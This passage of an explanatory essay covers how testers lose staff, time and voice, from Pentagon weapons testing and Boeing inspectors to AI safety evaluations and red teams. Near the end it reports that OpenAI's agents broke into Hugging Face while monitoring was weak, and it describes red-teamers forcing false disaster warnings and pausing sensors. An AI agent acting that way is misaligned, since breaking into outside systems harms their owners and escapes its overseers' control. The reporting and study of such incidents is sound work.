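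Some of this has support outside the administration. Kendall thought DOT&E valuable but "burdensome", and said its scope had grown over the years and that trimming it might make sense. Zacharias acknowledged that DOT&E did work the statute does not mention, such as looking for new testing technologies. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

In November 2025 Hegseth made the argument about speed more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Waiting three extra years for a better missile also endangers soldiers, and test reports do not record that danger. But the argument works only if somebody still finds out which risks the department is taking. For example, a commander can plan around a radar that fails in heavy rain if testers have recorded the fault.

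LaPlante replied to the charge of duplication by saying that the office is meant to provide a second look. The Air Force's own test centre may find a fault but lack the "clout" to get it fixed, whereas DOT&E can tell Congress. Robert Behler, who led the office in President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also questioned the cut, saying that it "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy".

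The promised saving is large relative to the office's running cost, which CBS News put at about $377 million, but small relative to the programs it oversees. A 10 percent overrun on a $3 billion weapon is $300 million, so the saving disappears if the lost oversight would have prevented one such overrun a year. Nobody knows whether it would have. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the substantial redesign of the KC-46 tanker's remote viewing system as the sort of problem the office is supposed to prevent. But that problem arose while DOT&E still had its full staff, so it is better evidence for testing in general than for any particular number of testers.

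The staff cuts may also have had an unofficial motive. Several unnamed sources told Defense News, in a report carried by Military Times, that senior leaders were frustrated by DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the President's missile defence project. They described the decision as the final provocation after long-standing tensions with the services. One recalled hearing that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome, and the sources may have had their own reasons to speak. If they were right, the office lost staff partly because it was doing its job, and better evidence about workloads would not have prevented the cuts.

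### A higher risk, but no confirmed failure

GAO found that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. DOT&E staff told GAO that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had increased. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office missed.

It is too early to expect one, because GAO finished its work about a year after the memo, and major weapons take much longer than that to go from a test plan to regular use. Part of the evidence also comes from action officers, who have an obvious interest in a bigger office, though few other people can know which programmes nobody is monitoring properly.

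A report that Congress requested from the Pentagon on how the reorganisation affected testing could have helped to settle the matter. It was due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the department had not submitted it by May. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon had also not consistently analysed the effects of cutting its civilian staff by about 10 per cent, or more than 78,000 people, in 2025. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind the $300 million, and DOT&E was by then studying its own workload.

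Outsiders will now find it harder to spot a decline because they can no longer compare DOT&E's annual reports from before and after the cut. DOT&E has taken the reports, including old ones, off its public website, and readers need a Defense Department identity card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses.

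### Volunteers in the early AI companies

The first problem at many companies that build or use AI was that no one had the job of checking for harm. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All did some "responsible AI" work, a broad label for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Eleven did it in their own time, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

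In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model that was on its way to release. But the volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers. A manager can reasonably ask why a volunteer's ordinary work is late. Several interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

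The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so 11 out of 26 is not an estimate for the whole industry. The interviews are also old, so they are useful mainly as a starting point for judging what has changed since.

### What 161 studies report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger body of evidence in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do this work in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until nothing new turned up, with a cut-off in August 2025. They read all the papers themselves, without generative AI, and sorted the findings into themes. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies.

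According to the review, more companies have had dedicated posts and regular procedures since about 2023, such as routine tests for whether a model treats groups of people differently. In earlier studies, this work often depended on one enthusiastic employee.

Many of the studies describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, and more than 120 report that companies give this work a lower priority than building AI systems. Managers tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to the main models, which leaves few for testing. Teams also lack designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users. Where such jobs exist, they are often insecure, and so presumably easy to cut when a company reorganises.

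People on understaffed teams compensate by working beyond their official roles, which the studies widely cite as a major cause of burnout. Some of their colleagues avoid the field and choose work with better resources. Understaffing can therefore drive people away, and each departure adds to the load on those who stay. Start-ups have a harder time than large companies because they are often struggling to survive and have no separate team.

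More than 120 of the papers also find that people with responsible-AI duties lack expertise or training, so adding staff would not solve every problem. Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In other research, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing which ones suited their case. Testing by unqualified staff can be worse than no testing if the results reassure people who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

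The review is limited evidence about AI safety teams. Most of the work it covers concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, rather than whether a model can help build a weapon. It counts papers rather than companies, and all the reviewers had themselves published studies that qualified for inclusion. People who volunteer for an interview about their job may be more frustrated than those who don't, and nearly everyone in a large organisation thinks their team is too small. Still, many research groups reported the same complaint over six years, and some of the studies compare staffing for this work with staffing for model development, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as ordinary grumbling.

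### Staffing AI evaluations

AI developers seldom publish how many people run their safety evaluations. Without that number and a list of the models and risks each team covers, outsiders can't calculate even the crude staffing ratio that can be calculated for the Pentagon.

Totals for "safety" staff can also be misleading. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, five times the number of civilians Hegseth left at DOT&E. This shows how quickly a rich company can find people once it decides a problem is urgent. But the company overlooked evaluations in that effort, so the extra staff did not mean that enough people were checking the test environments. Product engineers would also need time to learn the job, and they could not replace the specialists who judge a model's answers.

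The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to setting a staffing rule. Companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to forming evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger being assessed. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field.

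Under the code, these teams also need adequate staff and engineering support, and enough computing power to make long runs, carry out several at once and repeat them. Where appropriate, they should have access to a model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

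This is more detailed than the American statute on DOT&E, especially on expertise. A team that tests for biological weapons without a biologist would fairly clearly be in breach. The duty on numbers is much weaker. "Adequate" staffing is about as open to argument as "sufficient professional staff", a phrase that did not stop the Pentagon from cutting 126 authorised posts to 30. A company could make the duty easier to check by publishing a yearly table like GAO's, showing the number of evaluators in each field and the number of models they had to test.

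## Time: deadlines, queues and late testing

Testers with enough staff and equipment still need time, and they tend to lose it because testing comes last. Suppose a company allows 20 months to develop a product and 4 months to test it, and announces the launch date at the start. If development overruns by just 15 per cent, to 23 months, the testers lose three of their four months, although nobody decided that the product needed less testing. If they find a serious fault in the remaining month, the company can't fix it and repeat the test without missing the launch.

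### Tests at the end of a late project

American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a new capability, according to GAO's July 2026 annual assessment (summarised in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, 2026). The Air Force has cut the planned test flights of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five. Its officials told GAO that the schedule had effectively no margin left and that a major failure would probably leave too little time for all five flights. They consider at least the first three critical to deciding whether to buy the missile in fiscal 2027.

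At 95 per cent confidence, seven flights without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 35 per cent. Five would rule out only rates above 45 per cent, and three only rates above 63 per cent. Engineers also learn a lot from the measurements they make on each flight, and they lose those measurements when a flight is cancelled.

A programme can also meet its deadline by starting production before testing ends. In April 2026 the Air Force decided to begin producing the T-7 training jet, though most of its developmental testing will continue until April 2028. If testers find a fault in 2027, the Air Force may have to repair aircraft it has already bought as well as change the design.

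Money also runs short late in a programme. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, a 2011 article by Gilmore, then director of DOT&E, put the average extra cost of operational testing at 0.65 per cent of a programme's total cost. Even so, testing can take up a large part of the budget in the year it happens, when managers have few other places to save.

Officials may also send a weapon for testing before it is ready. Gilmore complained in January 2014 that this still happened and led to costlier problems, according to *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014). An earlier example was the Navy's Remote Minehunting System, a remotely operated vehicle that tows a sensor, which lost its certification for an operational test in 2007 because it was unreliable. In 2011 the vehicle still ran for only 20 to 45 hours between serious failures, against a requirement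 of 150 hours for the whole system, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*.

### Why a fully busy unit is slow

Items also lose time waiting for each other. For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its test is:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a unit can finish 5 tests a month. If 4 items arrive each month, the average item takes 1 / (5 − 4) = 1 month from arrival to completion. If 4.8 arrive, it takes 1 / (5 − 4.8) = 5 months. A fifth more work makes the average item take five times as long. The test still takes about six days on average, and the item spends the rest of the time waiting. The average backlog, including the item under test, grows from 4 items to 24.

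The unit slows down so much because testers can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives one week, that week's capacity is lost, and if three items arrive the next, the testers need spare capacity to catch up. With 4 arrivals a month, they are idle a fifth of the time and catch up fairly quickly. With 4.8, they are idle only 4 per cent of the time, so a backlog can last for months. A manager who cuts the number of testers because some are idle may save a little on salaries but delay every project that needs a test.

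The formula assumes that items arrive at random, join a single queue and are tested one at a time, and that test lengths vary at random. If every test took the same time, the busy unit would take 2.6 months per item, not 5. Bunched arrivals, which are common before a launch, make the wait longer. The result is a long-run average and applies only when arrivals stay below capacity, because otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

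Repeat tests count as arrivals too. If one test in six ends in a failure and the item comes back after repair, 4 new items a month become:

4 / (1 − 1/6) = 4.8 tests a month

Each visit then takes 5 months, and the average item spends 6 months with the unit across all its visits. A developing team that sends in an unready item therefore slows down everyone else. Adding enough capacity to finish 6 tests a month would cut each visit to about 25 days.

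But a company with a fixed launch date won't wait five months. Its testers will probably shorten each test to keep up, so anyone who looks only for late reports will miss the overload.

The Air Force's Miniature Air Launched Decoy, which imitates an aircraft to confuse enemy air defences, had to queue for a test range. Only one Pentagon range had the electronic warfare environment the decoy needed, and other test programmes and training exercises needed the same land and airspace. The range also lacked qualified staff, so analysing and distributing the data took more than two months. The operational test ran over three years late, though the decoy's own failures contributed to the delay. DOT&E credited the test with finding two kinds of failure that would otherwise have appeared on the first day of combat.

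### Does testing delay projects?

When a test shows that a missile doesn't work, the programme will probably be late, but skipping the test would not have fixed the missile. The Pentagon's studies of late programmes therefore distinguish between trouble in running a test, such as a missing target or a faulty instrument, and faults that the test found in the weapon. Analysts reviewed each programme's history and assigned it one or more causes. The causes were trouble in running tests, faults found in developmental tests, faults found in operational tests, problems with funding or management, and problems with manufacturing, software or integration.

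The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) produced the first count in March 2011, and DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost* (2011) reported it. Gilmore's article covered a larger set, and DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014) covered 115 of the 320 programmes DOT&E then oversaw. It included only programmes that were at least six months late and whose decision on full-rate production (ordering the weapon in quantity) came after 2000.

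| Study | Programmes | Trouble running tests | Faults found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA, March 2011 | 41 | 6 (15%) | About two-thirds in developmental tests |
| Gilmore, December 2011 | 67 | 8 (12%) | 56 (84%) |
| DOT&E, August 2014 | 115 | 26 (23%) | 87 (76%) |

Most programmes had more than one cause. In June 2011, Gilmore and Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed a memo that put the number at seven programmes out of 40 (Military Periscope, 2011). The exact figures therefore varied even within a few months.

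DOT&E was judging itself and had a lot at stake. Inside Defense noted that the 2014 figures could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. Defense Industry Daily called the office's conclusion "self-protective", but also true as long as the office tests the right things. If testers insist on a feature that troops will never need, its absence will count in the study as a fault in the weapon. IDA was hardly neutral either, since it supplied many of the office's contract analysts.

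Coding the causes of delay involved judgement. In 2011 Gilmore said that testing alone had delayed one programme, an Army command system called FBCB2, whose test unit had deployed elsewhere. In 2014 DOT&E listed a second cause for FBCB2's delay and reported that problems running tests were never the only reason for a delay. The office mentioned waits for targets, test aircraft and range time in its 2011 notes on AARGM, a missile that attacks radars, but did not count AARGM among the programmes with problems running tests until 2014. Changes like these may explain part of the rise to 23 per cent.

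DOT&E also overstated its statistical results. In its *FY 2014 Annual Report*, Gilmore wrote that faults found in testing significantly affected the length of a delay, while trouble in running tests did not. His analysts treated p-values below 0.10 as significant. (A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none exists.) But the p-value was 0.11 for faults found in operational tests and above 0.30 for those found in developmental tests. It was also above 0.30 for trouble in running tests. The clearest link was with manufacturing, software and integration problems, with a p-value of 0.001.

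A bigger difficulty is that the studies measure delay as how far a programme slipped behind a published schedule. If a schedule includes two years of testing and the programme keeps to it, the studies record no delay, even though troops wait those two years. The studies also leave out nearly all programmes that finished on time, so they can't show whether programmes with more testing tend to be later.

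Often only the decision on full-rate production was delayed. The decision on the MQ-9 Reaper drone came more than seven years late without affecting deliveries. The Army's Patriot PAC-3 missile system appears in the study as 15 years late because a 2002 test showed that it fell short of some key requirements. The Army kept buying the missiles, two years' supply at a time, and Patriot units fought in Iraq in 2003.

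Testing itself does cause some delays. The Navy had trouble running tests in 16 of its 43 late programmes, often because ships or targets were unavailable. The Missile Defense Agency could not develop targets fast enough for flight tests of THAAD, a missile defence system, and two target failures prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018). The target work was underfunded, so spending more on test equipment might have saved time.

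Two studies from outside the test office reached similar conclusions. In 2011, after hearing managers complain about testers, the Pentagon's acquisition office commissioned interviews with senior officials. Gilmore reports that its team found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited cost and schedule increases. The timing mattered because, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), industry had helped write proposals to make DOT&E consider cost and schedule before asking for more realistic tests.

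Together, the studies are good evidence that faults in weapons delay programmes much more than running tests does. They do not show that every test is worth the time it takes.

### Testing earlier and in rounds

Even a necessary test can waste time if it comes too late. The developers of Spider, a networked system of anti-personnel munitions, first tested whether it met its technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could use it. In operational tests, soldiers could not operate it or keep it working. The Army tested it repeatedly from 2005, changing the software and training, until it passed in November 2012. Full-rate production was seven years late. Giving a few soldiers an early prototype might have revealed the problem while the design was easier to change.

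In its December 2025 report on weapons testing, GAO recommended that testers help plan a programme from the start and test it in repeated rounds. Leading companies do this, but GAO found these practices largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes on which the Pentagon spends most. In nearly half of the eight programmes GAO examined closely, officials had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the weapon.

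Testers who join a programme late may find that the contract does not entitle them to the manufacturer's data. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and computer models sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said some programmes put off contacting them while engineers dealt with technical problems, although an early test might help most at that stage. Officials at the Air Force Test Center admitted that testers had also caused delays, because they did not usually share findings until the final report was signed.

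Splitting a test into rounds gives the developing team its first results sooner. Suppose the unit with a capacity of 5 tests and 4 arrivals a month divides each test into four equal rounds. It can finish 20 rounds a month and has 16 to do, so on the same assumptions each round takes 1 / (20 − 16) = 0.25 months. The four rounds still take a month in total, but the team learns of the first faults after about a week.

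But each round takes time to set up. If this reduces capacity to 17 rounds a month, each round takes 1 month, including the wait, and all four take 4 months. GAO therefore emphasises digital twins, computer models that represent a particular weapon closely enough for testers to test changes on them. Army testers said they could run far more simulations than tests on a physical range, and could include weather that the range did not have that day. But simulations save time only if they are accurate, and someone has to check them against the real weapon.

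The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, though the Air Force thought its policy already covered much of the advice. The Navy refused to require formal agreements on how users would give feedback throughout testing, because its policy was already for programmes to work with fleet operators. The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings. GAO agreed that the department should weigh costs but gave no estimate.

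GAO found no evidence that the eight programmes had used the practices it recommends, so it could not compare the speed of programmes that used them with the speed of those that did not. Testers who help to plan a programme may also become less willing to criticise it. The advice is not new, as the Pentagon's own test offices were already promising early and frequent contact with programme managers in 2011. Another policy may therefore achieve little unless managers have a reason to follow it.

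### Days or months for AI models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Testers had only days to examine a new model, o3, whereas GPT-4 had six months of tests, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the cut affected "staff and groups", which suggests that both employees and outsiders had less time. One current tester called the cut "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

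There were also complaints about which versions of its models OpenAI tested. Some evaluations used checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and a former technical employee called this bad practice because the company kept developing the model afterwards. OpenAI had also committed to giving models extra training on specially prepared data to test how much they could help someone determined to misuse them, for example to make biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

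OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training, and that the company followed best practice and described its methods openly.

Six months for GPT-4 is not a perfect yardstick, because evaluators probably had to invent many of their methods for it and could reuse them later. A company can also run automated tests on more machines to finish sooner. But people still have to prepare data, investigate strange answers and decide what the results mean. Suppose that an evaluation takes 30 days, 20 of them for automated runs and 10 for human work. If the automated part becomes ten times faster, the total is:

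20 / 10 + 10 = 12 days

Even with unlimited computing power, the evaluation would take 10 days. Automation can therefore justify a large cut in testing time, but a company would also have to reduce the human work to finish in three days rather than the 20 working days that the European Union's code gives as an example.

Testing checkpoints may be a good way to save time, since it resembles the early rounds of testing that GAO recommends. A few days may be enough to check what has changed in the final version if evaluators have studied the model for months during training, but far too few if they first see it a week before release. The number of days before launch doesn't show which case applies, so OpenAI could answer its critics better by publishing when each evaluation began and which version it used.

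By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days instead of weeks to study models before release. Most of the people Axios named worked outside the large AI developers, so this is mainly evidence about outside testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said outside evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because it gives them access voluntarily, and he partly attributed short testing periods to this. An in-house team can start testing during training without relying on voluntary access, though it may face the same launch date.

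Usage limits make a short test even weaker. It takes 30,000 runs to rule out a dangerous behaviour that occurs in more than one run in 10,000. Outsiders limited to 1,000 runs a day would need a month to do that many, and in five days they could rule out only rates above about one in 1,700. An in-house team with its own machines could do all 30,000 runs in five days if the company gave it enough computing power.

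Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should also test models during training. They would have more time, but they would need access to checkpoints that companies guard closely.

A pause gives testers more time only if they can keep working and the release date moves, so the pauses of 2026 did not necessarily help them. Anthropic's pause covered cybersecurity evaluations, so it initially took testing time away. After such a pause, the postponed evaluations may all arrive at once, and a unit with little spare capacity could take months to complete them.

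## Reporting: how findings are softened, delayed or kept inside

A tester who finishes in time still has to get the result to someone who can act on it. Suppose a carmaker's test unit fast-charges 40 battery packs, 30 in a warm room and 10 below freezing. Three packs catch fire, all of them from the cold group. The tester's notes now show an alarming fire rate of three in ten for fast charging below freezing.

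The tester may weaken this finding before anyone else sees it. If the last person to delay a launch ended up in a dull job, the tester may call the fires "thermal events", or leave them out until a second trial confirms them. The tester's manager then has to summarise 20 pages on one slide, and writes that 37 of the 40 packs (92.5 per cent) passed, which is true but leaves out the effect of the cold.

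The developing team may object to the test method, for example by saying that the unit used the wrong charger. Such objections are often right, and a unit that ignored them would raise many false alarms. But if the unit has to hold the finding until everyone agrees on the method, and a repeat trial takes six weeks, the finding will come too late for a launch that is four weeks away. The unit could instead report the finding to senior managers immediately and include the objection.

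Even an accurate report may reach too few people. A lawyer worried about lawsuits may restrict it to five readers and leave out the person who writes the owner's manual. Newport similarly kept its 1941 depth results from the submarine commands. Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that could help malicious actors, and commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. But a restriction meant to keep information from competitors can easily keep it from colleagues who need it.

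The company may also punish the tester, by dismissal or, less visibly, with a poor appraisal. This usually happens after the tester has reported the finding, so it mainly affects whether testers report the next one. An auditor can find what a manager left out by comparing the tester's notes with the manager's slide, but a finding that the tester decided not to write down leaves no record.

### Wilhelm Hueper at DuPont

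The chemical company DuPont opened its Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology in Delaware in 1935 to test its chemicals and study illness among its workers. Bladder tumours were already an urgent problem. The German surgeon Ludwig Rehn had described them in dye workers in 1895, and by the early 1930s DuPont's doctors were finding them in workers at its dye works in Deepwater, New Jersey. Wilhelm Hueper, a German-born pathologist, recalled warning the company about the danger before it hired him.

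Dye workers handled several related chemicals, so it was hard to tell from a list of patients which one had caused the disease. At Haskell, Hueper and his colleagues Wiley and Wolfe gave one of the chemicals, beta-naphthylamine, to 16 dogs over about two years, and 13 developed bladder tumours. They published the experiment in 1938, and it became some of the best evidence that beta-naphthylamine caused the disease.

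Hueper's experiments on dogs could not show how much of the chemical workers were taking in, so he had to see the dye works on an ordinary day. In his unpublished memoir, *Adventures of a Physician in Occupational Cancer* (1976), he described visiting the area that made beta-naphthylamine and finding it surprisingly clean. A worker told him that the staff had spent the night cleaning it for his visit. Hueper asked to go straight to the building that made benzidine, another suspect chemical, and found its dust everywhere. He complained in writing to Irénée du Pont, a senior member of the family that controlled the company. He wrote that he got no answer and that the company never let him into those areas again.

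DuPont dismissed Hueper in 1937, before the dog study appeared. He said this was because of his persistence over the dye works, and that the company restricted what he could publish both before and after he left. Historians including Robert Proctor and Christopher Sellers have written about his career, but the story of the cleaned-up workshop and the reason for his dismissal both rest on his word. He had reason to resent the company, and he finished the memoir almost 40 years after his dismissal.

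DuPont's medical director, George Gehrmann, contributed to a published symposium on the tumours in 1934, and the dog study appeared in a scientific journal. Yet the company went on making beta-naphthylamine until 1955. Michaels (1988), in *Waiting for the Body Count*, criticises the American dye industry for continuing to expose workers after it had good evidence of the danger. If Hueper's account is right, DuPont kept its own pathologist from finding out how badly its workers were exposed, even though it allowed the chemical's danger to be made public.

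### Pressure on Boeing's delegated inspectors

Surveys can show whether testers' fear of speaking up is widespread. Some of the best-known surveys come from Boeing, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain employees, known as unit members, decide on its behalf whether a design or an aircraft meets safety rules. Boeing still pays these employees.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed employees who were authorised to do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. It asked them about "undue pressure", meaning pressure that could interfere with their judgement. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived such pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the results from a whistleblower and reported them in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed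 346 people.

According to press accounts, more than 500 employees replied. That would be strong evidence about a workforce of 600 but weaker evidence about one of 1,500, because people who reply may differ from those who don't. Employees who have felt no pressure may not bother to answer, which would make the 39 per cent figure too high. Those who fear reprisals may not trust a promise of anonymity, which would make it too low. A low response rate therefore doesn't show in which direction the figure is wrong. Employees may also have disagreed about when an ordinary deadline becomes undue pressure.

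The FAA ran its own, much smaller survey in 2021, questioning 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 unit members. About a third described pressure or other obstacles to their independence. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether conditions had improved since 2016.

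Congress also ordered a review by a panel of outside and government experts, which reported in February 2024. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, examined over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that senior managers and other staff had very different views of Boeing's safety culture, and that confusion over the various ways to report a concern might discourage people from using them.

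Boeing had by then reorganised how it managed its unit members. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first. Such retaliation is hard to prove, because a unit member who receives a smaller rise after refusing to approve an aircraft may never learn whether the refusal was the reason.

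In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case an employee outside the delegated unit pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had found that it did not meet the standards. The surveys had covered this kind of pressure, and the alleged incident happened while the expert panel was at work.

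Unlike most in-house testers, Boeing's unit members acted for a regulator that could fine their employer. If many of them still worried about reporting pressure, testers without that backing may well worry more.

### What happens to red teams' findings

The people who try to make AI systems misbehave usually have no such backing. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Some worked inside technology companies, and others for contractors, universities or government projects.

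Eleven of them described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes, so managers have a reason to hope testers won't find anything serious. One tester at a contractor recalled that his boss suggested going easy on the blue team, which defends the system against the red team's attacks, and hinted on the fifth day of a test that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

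Another contractor's team tested weather prediction software. The testers made it produce false disaster warnings, which the leaders at first thought might work as promotion on social media. But the team also got into the underlying system and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered them to stop. Various leaders then began hinting to the testers that their approach was "unsustainable". The flaw lay in the system's design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

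If the sensors were supplying real forecasts, stopping the attack may have been sensible. The leaders could still have recorded the flaw and decided what to do about it. Instead, according to the tester, they wanted the defenders to win, so a dispute about the method became one about the result.

Managers can also prevent a finding by controlling what the team looks for. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. The expert's manager also told testers to avoid attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them, which meant that testers would miss any old attack that still worked. At a social media company, four people monitored separate lists of keywords and limited their discussions to those words.

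Red teams often had too little standing to push back. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But a tester can raise the team's standing by finding a better method. One used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many convincing variants, and his colleagues adopted the technique. He said the red team eventually led the exercises.

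Testers at universities had more freedom, and two said they reported findings directly to the models' regulators. Companies had a reason to avoid reporting to regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be only "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably punish the least compliant company.

These interviews show how pressure can work, but not how common it is. The stories about letting the defenders win came from two testers, and the study does not include their bosses' accounts. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and some may have mistaken ordinary criticism for an attempt to silence them. The study also has little information on the largest American AI developers, which have bigger teams and attract more public attention.

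### The personal risk of raising a problem

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an American study, looked at what happens to the person who brings bad news. It drew on 25 interviews, mostly with people who had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the study may be missing the people with the most to fear. Four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them.

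One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his former company. He left because he expected to notice a problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to decide whether to stop a product. Another said arguing loudly for slowing down was "a risky thing" because her company had no regular process for it and she had to appeal to senior managers.

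Most product teams seemed friendly to the ethics team, but managers judged them on launch dates and business targets. One former engineer said that at times no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because the company could replace a manager whose trust a tester had spent months gaining. One intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out what people had tried on earlier projects.

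Some interviewees learned to present their findings differently. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them build a better product. This can get a fault fixed, and may be the best way to do it. But if everyone describes harm to users as a quality problem, senior leaders may never learn how many harms the company has found.

The researchers also interviewed a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that fairness issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. He may have been sincere, since a manager whose staff soften or withhold bad news has little reason to doubt that things are going well.

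Ali and colleagues conducted their interviews around 2022, before most companies had built their current safety teams, and studied ethics work more than dangerous capabilities. Their account of personal risk is still relevant because newer teams also have to bring unwelcome results to colleagues preparing a launch.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 29 October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about how it had treated warnings from its own staff, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Citing the New York Times, they said that in the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.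 The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

If this account is right, the warnings reached the people who could act on them but not the politicians who were asking about the incident. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on the old records, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have helped, though a monitor is easier to build for an attack that has already happened.

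The second dispute began with a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal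 Chats*.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it said the three had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it normally kept employment matters private.

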